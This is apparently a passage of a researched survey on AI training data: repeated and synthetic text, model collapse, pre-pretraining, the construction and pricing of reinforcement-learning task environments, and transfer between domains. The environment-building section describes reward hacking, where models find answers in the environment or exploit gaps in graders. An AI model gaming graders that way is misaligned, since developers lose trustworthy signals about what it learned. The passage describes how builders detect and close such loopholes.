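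Changing the kind of model may also help. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden parts of a text instead of always predicting the next token. When text is scarce, they get substantially more from each unique token, according to research cited in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Text written by language models

Instead of repeating text, a developer can have a language model write more of it. Three methods are common.

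- In rephrasing, the model rewrites an existing passage in different words or in another format, such as a dialogue or an encyclopedia entry.
- In question generation, it writes questions that a passage answers, along with the answers.
- In distillation, one model trains on text that another has written, with or without a source passage.

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what rewriting can do. Let W be the facts about the world, C a body of text and S synthetic text produced from C alone. Then

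I(W; S) ≤ I(W; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting a chemistry textbook cannot add a reaction that the textbook leaves out, unless the model doing the rewriting learned about it elsewhere.

But a model rarely learns everything its training text contains, and rewriting can make the same information easier to learn. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this without any outside text or model. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The second model clearly outperformed the first and matched the loss they had projected for a single, infinitely large model trained on the original text.

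*It's All Training* (2026) trains models entirely on synthetic text generated from seed articles. On questions about 500 Wikipedia entities, these models were more accurate than models of similar size trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. But the seed articles determine which facts a model memorizes, so a model trained on articles about elephants learns nothing about giraffes. The token count also excludes the human text used to train the models that wrote the synthetic text.

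Rewriting can lose information as well. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method for extracting individual facts from Wikipedia and writing new text around each one, and warns that extraction errors can end up in the training text. A model may also fail to learn a fact that is stated correctly. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases, like repeats, add less and less as a developer makes more of them.

New information has to come from outside the original text. It often comes from a stronger model trained on more text, so people still wrote the information, but in other texts. This applies to the roughly 10 trillion machine-generated tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining mix.

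Another source of information is a check on whether the generated text is correct. Villalobos and colleagues judged synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easy, and cited AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. A proof contains nothing its axioms did not already imply, but finding it takes work, so a model with limited computing power benefits from seeing the result. However, a program that checks proofs is a grader, so this kind of synthetic text depends on the same human contribution as a task environment.

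### Does training on synthetic text ruin models?

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues reported what became known as model collapse. When each model trains on the previous model's output, the models lose information about the original human writing, and their text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model trains only on a million documents written by its predecessor. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there would be about a 37% chance, (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, that none of the first model's million documents mentioned the disease. Later models would then have no text from which to learn about it.

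Developers can, however, keep the original documents. If every generation trains on the human text as well as the synthetic text, the disease stays in the training set. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing the two reduced the damage. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, mixing allowed the second model to beat the first, although they ran only one generation. They add that the most optimistic earlier study did not match its comparisons for computing power or amount of data. The evidence that mixing prevents collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that synthetic text is the best use of a training budget.

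Developers do not fully control the mixture, because synthetic text is also spreading across the web. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) found signs of AI generation in about one in three new web pages. Old collections of web pages preserve human writing up to the early 2020s, but they do not cover recent events or new technologies. For those topics, developers have to pick out the human pages or check the synthetic ones.

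### Sequences that nobody wrote

Another line of research uses no human writing in the first stage of training. In this stage, called pre-pretraining, the model learns to predict sequences generated by a simple program before moving on to ordinary text. Researchers hope this teaches general skills, such as keeping track of something mentioned much earlier, so that the model can use its human text to learn everything else.

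In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on English. Every opening bracket in these strings must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict such a string, a model has to remember which brackets are still open. A model with one billion parameters trained this way reached the same loss on English with 33% fewer tokens in total than one trained without the brackets. Starting with random strings made the model worse, as did training on brackets for too long.

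*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. Each sequence uses a new network, so the language model has to work out the rule from the grids it has already seen. The warm-up took only 164 million tokens. In the best case, the model then reached the ordinary model's final performance 1.6 times as fast, with about 37% fewer tokens.

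*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. Its models, trained on simple operations such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, matched ordinary ones with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cast doubt on these savings. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a similar benefit, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, which measures prediction error. But when they changed the scale of the random numbers in the model's initial token embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the advantage of the warm-up disappeared. Jiang and colleagues had tested a related explanation on small algorithmic tasks by shuffling the warmed-up weights within each layer, which keeps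 their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit vanished, so the warm-up did teach the model something in that case. On real text, though, better initial weights may give similar gains with less computation.

Stern and colleagues also compared the warm-up with other uses of the same computing power. With only 100 million tokens of human text, extra passes over that text worked better than any artificial sequence they tried. When they did not count the computing power used for the warm-up, it helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with one billion. Models also began to forget the artificial sequences as soon as ordinary training started. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve the prediction of ordinary text.

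Other results are mixed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a warm-up on bracket strings for six European languages and found that it does not always help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a warm-up on bracket strings mostly improved benchmark scores. The evidence so far shows savings when models train on very small amounts of text, but it is doubtful that these savings extend to the amounts that developers of large models use.

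*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pretrain without any human text. One model writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a second learns to predict their output. The first model earns a reward when an output would push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. This rules out sequences the second model has already mastered and pure noise, which no model can learn to predict.

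The second model steadily improved during training at predicting English, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. Training on programs drawn from a fixed random distribution led to much slower progress. Cowsik and colleagues used English text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not to update the weights.

Such a model can learn that sequences repeat, nest and follow rules. It cannot learn that Paris is in France or what "tenant" means in a contract, because no program's output depends on those facts. The warm-up experiments have the same limit. Lee and colleagues reset the token embeddings before ordinary training, so their models had to learn every word from human text.

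### Which text is scarce

By total volume, developers have enough human text to keep training at today's scale, but not to keep multiplying the amount they use. The estimated stock is many times larger than any documented training set, but if demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private messages and closed social media would delay it by only about a year and a half. Using that text would also seriously violate people's privacy.

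Filters discard 60% to 90% of web pages, so good text is scarcer than text in general. Repetition and heavier weight decay help most with this shortage, because a developer can train several times on the best pages instead of once on everything.

Shortages are most severe for particular languages and skills. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If that share also holds for tokens, the web holds about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese text before filtering, and perhaps one or two trillion afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues put the usable text in one large web collection at around 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. The experiments with 100 million or 200 million tokens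 are therefore realistic for these languages, and an ensemble of small models is feasible to train.

People are also writing less about some skills. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak. Within two years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the number had fallen below 50,000, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) ("AI is eating up the internet, and we will soon have nothing left to feed it"). Programmers now ask chatbots many of those questions in private.

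Gaps like these can also limit reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue described earlier, a model could carry a skill over to a new setting only if at least a small share of its pretraining text used that setting. Adding a small amount of text that covers a missing setting may therefore help more than adding trillions of tokens of ordinary web pages.

Developers can also pay people to write small amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that rate, 11 or 12 people could write 100 million tokens, or about 80 million words, on one specialist subject in a year. Experts who have to think about what they write might be ten times slower, but the work would still take fewer than 120 people.

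## How do people build a task environment, and what does it cost?

Building a task environment takes software engineering as well as expert knowledge, and most of the trade is confidential. The fullest public account comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, half on calls and half in writing. The sample is small and anonymous, and many respondents sell environments, but buyers and sellers gave similar prices for a task.

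### Building a spreadsheet environment

One of Barber and Denain's example environments is a copy of Excel in which the model has to create a pivot table (a summary that groups the rows of a dataset) showing revenue by region. Suppose a company sets out to build it.

The engineers start with the replica, a program with cells, formulas, menus and a working pivot-table function. A copy lets them reset the workbook before every attempt and run thousands of attempts in parallel. They also decide how the model will use it, for example by looking at screenshots and clicking, or by calling functions such as "read these cells". The quality of these replicas varies a lot. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI system throw together a buggy copy, which is useless for training.

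Next, the builders create the data. A clean sales ledger would make the task too easy, so they add the irregularities of a real one, such as refunds, duplicate rows and regions with two spellings. Because they generate the ledger themselves, they know the right total for every region in advance. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), head of applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, recommends simulated systems partly because the designer can plant an answer and then ask the model to find it.

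Someone who knows the work then writes the prompt. It should read like a real request, but it also has to be clear about everything the grader will check. For example, "Show revenue by region" doesn't specify whether to subtract refunds. If the grader accepts only totals with refunds subtracted, a model that leaves them in fails, and training pushes it away from a sensible interpretation. According to one founder, domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more for this job than knowledge of machine learning.

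The grader compares the saved workbook with a reference solution. If the comparison is too strict, it rejects a correct table that lists the regions in a different order. If it is too loose, it accepts a workbook with no pivot table. Builders can quickly catch the worst mistakes by checking that the untouched workbook fails and the reference solution passes. Builders of coding tasks do the same. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that keeps a bug only if at least one test fails before the official fix and all the failing tests pass after it. This and other filters cut 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 tasks, the pool from which Golubev and colleagues chose their bugs.

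Next, a model attempts the task, perhaps 64 or 128 times. Since a model learns nothing from a group of identical scores, buyers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success across all the attempts. The second rule is a rough screen, because a task with a true success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of passing it in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 128. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so another expert tries to solve it without seeing the answer. The builders can then make the task easier, such as by cleaning up the ledger, or harder, such as by spreading it over several sheets.

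A set of tasks also needs a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested including tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because those at 0% may become learnable as the model improves. A developer might retire a task once its success rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, about 94% of groups of eight attempts would still include both successes and failures, so the likely reason is that the model has little left to gain from the task.

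A task can pass all these checks and still reward the wrong behaviour in training. The model may find the answer somewhere in the environment instead of working it out, or exploit a gap in what the grader checks. If a few such attempts satisfy the grader, training makes that behaviour more common. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to this kind of reward hacking the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

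Some hacks appear only once training begins, so Brown treats small training runs as part of building an environment. The builders train a model in that environment alone and watch how its behaviour changes, including which tools it uses and how a judging model describes its attempts. They can't rely on the score alone, because it rises whether the model is learning the task or learning to cheat. After closing a loophole, they have to repeat the earlier checks, since a stricter grader may reject honest solutions. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

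The finished replica can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often have one task each, because setting up a copy of a software project is relatively cheap.

### Work that is hard to grade

The pivot table is easy to grade because it has a right answer. If the builders also want a one-page memo explaining why revenue fell in the western region, thousands of memos would be good, and no simple program can grade them by comparing them with a reference.

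Brown gives research reports, flight bookings and refunds as similar cases. A program can confirm that the model booked a flight, but the best flight depends on preferences the traveller may not have stated. People can often recognize good work without being able to write a complete rule for it beforehand. Even code has this problem, because many repairs pass the same tests and some are much better engineered than others.

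Experts can judge such work, but too slowly for training. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that Kourabi and Patel describe, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations and pick the better one. If an expert took ten minutes to grade each memo, 64 attempts would take more than ten hours, and the updated model would then produce another 64 to grade.

Developers therefore use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, and a judging model that decides which criteria each attempt meets. Experts still write most rubrics. One for the memo might award:

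- 3 points for the correct total;
- 4 points for identifying the customer that the company lost;
- 2 points for separating the effect of prices from the effect of sales volume;
- 1 point for fitting on one page.

Partial credit lets the model learn from flawed memos. If a pass required all four, eight flawed memos would all score zero and the model would learn nothing. With points, memos that identify the lost customer score higher than otherwise similar ones that don't, and training can use the difference.

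But points for one thing can also make up for a serious mistake in another. A memo with the wrong total can earn 7 out of 10, while one with the correct total that misses the lost customer earns at most 6. A finance director might well prefer the memo with the correct total. The builders could give zero to any memo with the wrong total, but only if they foresaw the problem. Anything missing from the list, such as tact towards the regional manager, earns no points, and the model may lose it while learning to do the things that earn them.

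The judging model makes mistakes too. If eight memos are equally good, an exact check would give them equal scores, and the weights would not change. A judge may well give them slightly different scores, and GRPO then updates the weights as if the memos differed in quality. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies small differences. Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but a consistent preference, such as for longer memos, builds up.

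Judging models are more dependable when they check rollouts for hacks afterward. Brown finds that they can often recognize hacks that people find obvious in hindsight. This helps builders repair an environment, but it does not prevent the hack during the rollout.

When no reliable grader exists, a developer can fall back on supervised training, which needs only one good attempt for the model to imitate, without having to rank several. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw growing demand for supervised training on tasks that combine reasoning with tool use.

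### Why quality control is harder to scale than hiring

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said the only limit on revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality.

Every new task needs its own checks. Reviewers have to solve it without seeing the answer, read the trial attempts and repair the grader after the first training runs. They need much of the task author's expertise and a sense of what current models can do. Buyers also worry that contractors will have a language model write the tasks. Such tasks may look plausible until somebody tries to solve them.

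虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data") describes an extreme case in China. Subcontractors handed a 5-million-yuan order for training data down to one another until the price per item fell to 1.5–3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was done carefully and the rest was padding. In response, buyers train models with and without each supplier's data, which is a good test of the data's value but an expensive way to find a faulty task. They permanently drop suppliers whose data brings no improvement.

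Some tasks still contain errors after people have checked them. Before SWE-bench Verified, the 500-bug benchmark used in the Golubev experiment, was released, human reviewers screened it. OpenAI has since stopped using it, and 虎嗅网 reports that an audit of 138 of its tasks found material problems in 59.4%. The rate may well be different among the other 362.

### What buyers pay

Kourabi and Patel reported the price of an ordinary website replica. One interviewee gave Barber and Denain the figure for a complex product, and several interviewees agreed on the range for tasks.

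| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each |
| Exceptionally complex software task | $20,000, rarely |
| Exclusive use by one buyer | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The tasks can cost more than the replica. At $1,000 each, 300 tasks would cost $300,000, which is 15 times the price of an ordinary website replica and about the same as a faithful copy of Slack. The replica also stays useful for longer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas and reuses them for later models, whereas a task loses its value once the model has mastered it.

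Prices in China look similar. In November 2026, 虎嗅网 reported that a recording of a user's actions costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440 at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar), and one that covers a complete piece of work costs about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500). A recording still needs a goal and a grader before it becomes a task.

### Should a task cost thousands of dollars?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay much more for each task. They are the same three people who compared AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and the essay ends by inviting readers to join the company and build them.

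Their argument starts with the cost of training on a task. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the price that xAI was charging customers for output from its Grok 4 model. One training run then costs

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Spending only $100 on the task itself, they argue, would be like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year, developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected developers to move away from tasks generated by programs or written by low-paid contractors.

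All three numbers in the calculation are uncertain:

- The length of 500,000 tokens was a projection. Attempts at the most advanced tasks then averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run and $480 over five.
- Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek team made 16 attempts per question when training R1-Zero. With 16, the cost is $120 per run and $600 over five.
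- The price of $15 includes profit. Figures that Epoch AI collected put Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 at 40%. At that margin, $2,400 of computing power at list price costs the developer $1,440. Erdil and colleagues use the list price because the developer could have sold the computing power instead, which is fair only if customers would have bought it.

The bigger gap in the argument is the step from the cost of computing power to the right price for a task. Erdil and colleagues reason that the two inputs are complementary, so a developer should spend heavily on both, but that does not mean spending equally. Suppose the benefit of training is proportional to qᵃ · cᵇ, where q is spending on the task and c is spending on computing power. The best split of a fixed budget is then a/b dollars on the task for every dollar of computing power. With c at $2,400, the task should cost $2,400 if a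 and b are equal, but only $240 if a is a tenth of b. In this model, task prices rise with computing costs, as the essay predicts, but their level depends on the ratio a/b, which the essay does not estimate.

A rough calculation shows how much waste would justify the higher price. Suppose a cheap task costs $100, a carefully made one costs $2,000, and each uses $2,400 of computing power. The totals are then $2,500 and $4,400. If a share f of the cheap tasks is worthless and the rest are as good as the careful ones, each useful cheap task costs $2,500/(1 − f), so careful tasks are cheaper only if f is above 43%. If the developer drops worthless tasks after the first run, that threshold rises to 77%.

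The case for expensive tasks therefore depends on their being better than the cheap tasks that work. This is plausible, because a faulty grader can teach a model bad habits as well as waste computing power, and Erdil and colleagues argue that generated tasks are less varied and less informative. But a large computing bill is not by itself evidence for either point.

The forecast seems to have been about half right. Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000, from early 2026, was below "a few thousand dollars", and the Chinese prices from November 2026, after the forecast period ended, are no higher. Cheap tasks are also still in use. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, which would have cost about $25 million at $1,000 each. Automated construction, covered in a later section, costs far less. Laboratories rarely disclose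 what they pay for individual tasks, so some flagship models may have been trained on more expensive ones.

The other half of the forecast, a shift towards dedicated experts, has more support. 虎嗅 reports that the data company Handshake AI now employs about 800 experts full time. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which specialists at Mercor, another data company, prepared 1,928 tasks for training an open Qwen model. The model's first-try success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Expert-made tasks can therefore work, but the experiment didn't compare them with cheaper tasks, so it is unclear whether they are worth the extra money.

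### Who builds environments

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that specialize in environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Some copy websites, while others are more ambitious. Bespoke Labs, which has raised $40 million, simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets, email and chat messages (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

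Data-labelling companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human ratings and examples, but now sell environments too. Their advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly. The two groups are beginning to merge, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

AI developers also build environments themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps their training plans secret. For tasks about AI research, they already employ the experts they need.

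Software makers know their own products best, and several have formed partnerships with AI developers. Google is unusually well placed because it owns Sheets, Docs and Maps and can see how people use them. Other companies resist, including Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

### How much developers spend

The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not show that Anthropic spent that much. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $450 million. Wing has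 invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market.

The firmest figures for 2026 come from Mercor's accounts, but they cover more than environments. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), cites The Information's report that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of this, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires as contractors.

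Estimates for China are rougher. According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but gave no separate figure for environments. The number came from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. 虎嗅 estimates that China's core budget for high-end data is at most two billion yuan, or about $300 million. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different spending.

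Investors expect rapid growth. They valued AfterQuery, another supplier of training data, at $300 million in April 2026 and $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* ("Who writes, sells and marks the exams for large models?").

Computing power still costs far more than environments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. A billion dollars for environments would be 2% of that, though it would be nearly a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models in 2025. At $1,000 each, a billion dollars would buy a million tasks, about 40 times the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. If each task took one person a day to check and repair, about 4,000 reviewers would need a year to get through them all.

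## Does training in one kind of environment carry over to others?

The number of environments developers need depends on transfer, which is a model's improvement on kinds of task it did not practise. If transfer were strong, a few good environments would be enough, because practice on spreadsheets would also make a model better at handling insurance claims. If it were weak, every kind of work would need its own environments, tasks and graders, at the prices described above.

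Most controlled experiments on transfer use models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may transfer more, so these results are a better guide to what helps transfer than to how much transfer the best commercial systems can achieve.

### From one subject to another

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with automatic graders. It covers six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, where the model predicts a program's output without running it. They trained base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each resulting model on all six domains.

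Training in any one domain raised scores in mathematics, code and science. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much only when the model trained in that same domain. The gap is clearest in logic grid puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less on these puzzles. Guru-7B, which started from the same base model but had such puzzles in its training, scored 39%.

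Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The base models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice could draw those abilities out, whereas the other three domains required new skills. This fits the finding of Zhang, Neubig and Yue that reinforcement learning could not carry a skill into a setting that was nearly absent from the pretraining data. But the Guru team inferred rather than measured the models' exposure to each domain. Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, practice in other domains raised scores on easy tests but raised them much less on hard ones such as AIME.

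Improving a model in one subject can even make it worse in another. A model trained on only the harder mathematics problems scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range. But its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. Training on all six domains together did not cause this drop, and worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone.

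Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that whether training carries over depends on the training method as well as the subject. They compared more than 20 reasoning models with the models they came from. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics in two ways. One version imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and the other used reinforcement learning guided only by the final answers. Each score is an average over four benchmarks.

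| Type of test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Imitation training more than halved the score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less, which may be why it preserved those abilities. However, the gain on other kinds of reasoning is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because about two-thirds of it came from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A rise that large may be partly due to the base model not answering in the expected form.

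### Drawing out what the model already has

Some of the most striking cases of transfer come from training that seems to have little to do with the test. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model to score its replies. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements of which answers are better.

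| Test | Base model | Mathematics practice | Conversation practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AIME, 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest problems. Training on mathematics was not nearly as good for conversation, because checking the final answer does not reward the other qualities of a good reply. Conversation training still depends on people, because their preferences were used to train the reward model.

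The most likely reason such different kinds of practice produce nearly the same gain is that both make the model more reliable at something it could already do. Most of the gain in mathematics and code had appeared with 1,000 prompts, which supports this explanation. But the model learned more than how to format its answers, since reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%.

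Training on games can also carry over to other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and a miniature form of poker against copies of themselves. This raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added little. The games had to offer a real contest, since playing against an opponent that moved at random did not help.

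The gain was much smaller for models that had already had further training. An instruction-trained Llama model gained 2.0 points, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4. The second model had less room to improve, but the Llama model started at only 23.9%. This suggests that poker mostly drew out abilities that other training also draws out. If so, much of the gain from one environment is available only once, and a broad gain is weak evidence that a few environments would be enough.

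### When the model has to act

A model responds to mathematics problems and chat prompts with the same kind of action, writing an answer. An agent in an online shop or a computer terminal also has to learn which actions it can take and what the responses mean.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five simple environments (an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world) and tested them in all five. Training carried over very well from easy to hard tasks within an environment, but poorly to other environments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The same model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, and 3.4 in the others.

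That small average combines large gains and large losses. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Practice in the grid world cut the shopping score to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the model apparently came to rely on that list, which the shop does not provide.

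In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that success in other environments mostly fell after a model trained in one. After their 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in the household environment, its success rate in the shop environment fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. After it trained in the shop, its household success rate fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. Part of the drop in the shop was forgetting. The model could barely use the shop until 20 steps of training raised its success rate to 34.4%, and such a new skill may be easy to overwrite.

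Training in a more realistic environment did not necessarily transfer better. The model's success rate in a simulated science laboratory started at 18%. It fell to 13% after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and to 10% after training in the more lifelike household. The team suspects that the amount of information on the screen and the length of the plans matter more than realism, though four environments are too few to establish that. To test the effect of on-screen information, the team added irrelevant details to what the model saw during household training. The model's success rate in the shop afterwards was 23.8%, compared with 15.2% without the added details, but its success rate at Sokoban fell slightly.

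Developers can avoid most of the forgetting by training in several environments. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in the shop and then in the crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better at crafting than a model trained only on crafting. A model can therefore learn skills from many environments, but developers still have to build those environments.

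### What happens as environments are added

A different test is to increase the number of training environments and measure how well the model does in new ones. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 programs that each generate and check one kind of problem, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these programs and tested them on 50 others. Accuracy on the unseen problems rose with every increase. Each program can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement must come from greater variety rather than more problems.

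The team calls each of the 400 programs an environment, but the model only reads a question and writes an answer. Zhang and colleagues define an environment as a set of rules for acting, and by that definition the programs are closer to 400 kinds of task.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied environments, tasks and attempts per task separately. They measured loss as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

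L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the amount of whichever input they varied and L∞ is the loss that no amount of it would remove. Each doubling of D multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−α). For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts, so a doubling removes about 25%, 16% and 7% respectively. With few environments, adding tasks achieved almost nothing. The exponent for environments was slightly higher in larger models, at 0.38, 0.41 and 0.43 for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

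He and colleagues also asked what makes a new environment useful. In the software experiments, training on 64 versions of one project, each with different tools or feedback, gave an 18.0% success rate on unfamiliar projects. Training on eight versions of each of eight projects raised this to 26.1%, with the same number of environments and the same computing power. Across software, apps and websites, α was 0.44 for new "worlds" (projects, apps or sites) and 0.28 for new tools and feedback, about the same as for new tasks.

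For software at least, unfamiliar material seems to matter more than unfamiliar rules. This complicates Zhang and colleagues' view that practice under fixed rules cannot substitute for new rules.

He and colleagues calculate that new worlds are a better value than new tasks until each world costs roughly $40. They generated tasks for about 18 cents each, so $40 would buy about 220. At the prices human builders charge, a replica of an ordinary website costs the same as 10 to 100 tasks, and a replica of Slack the same as 150 to 1,500. If the break-even point were still about 220 tasks per world at those prices, more ordinary websites would be a better value than more tasks on existing ones, while a faithful copy of a complex product would be harder to justify.

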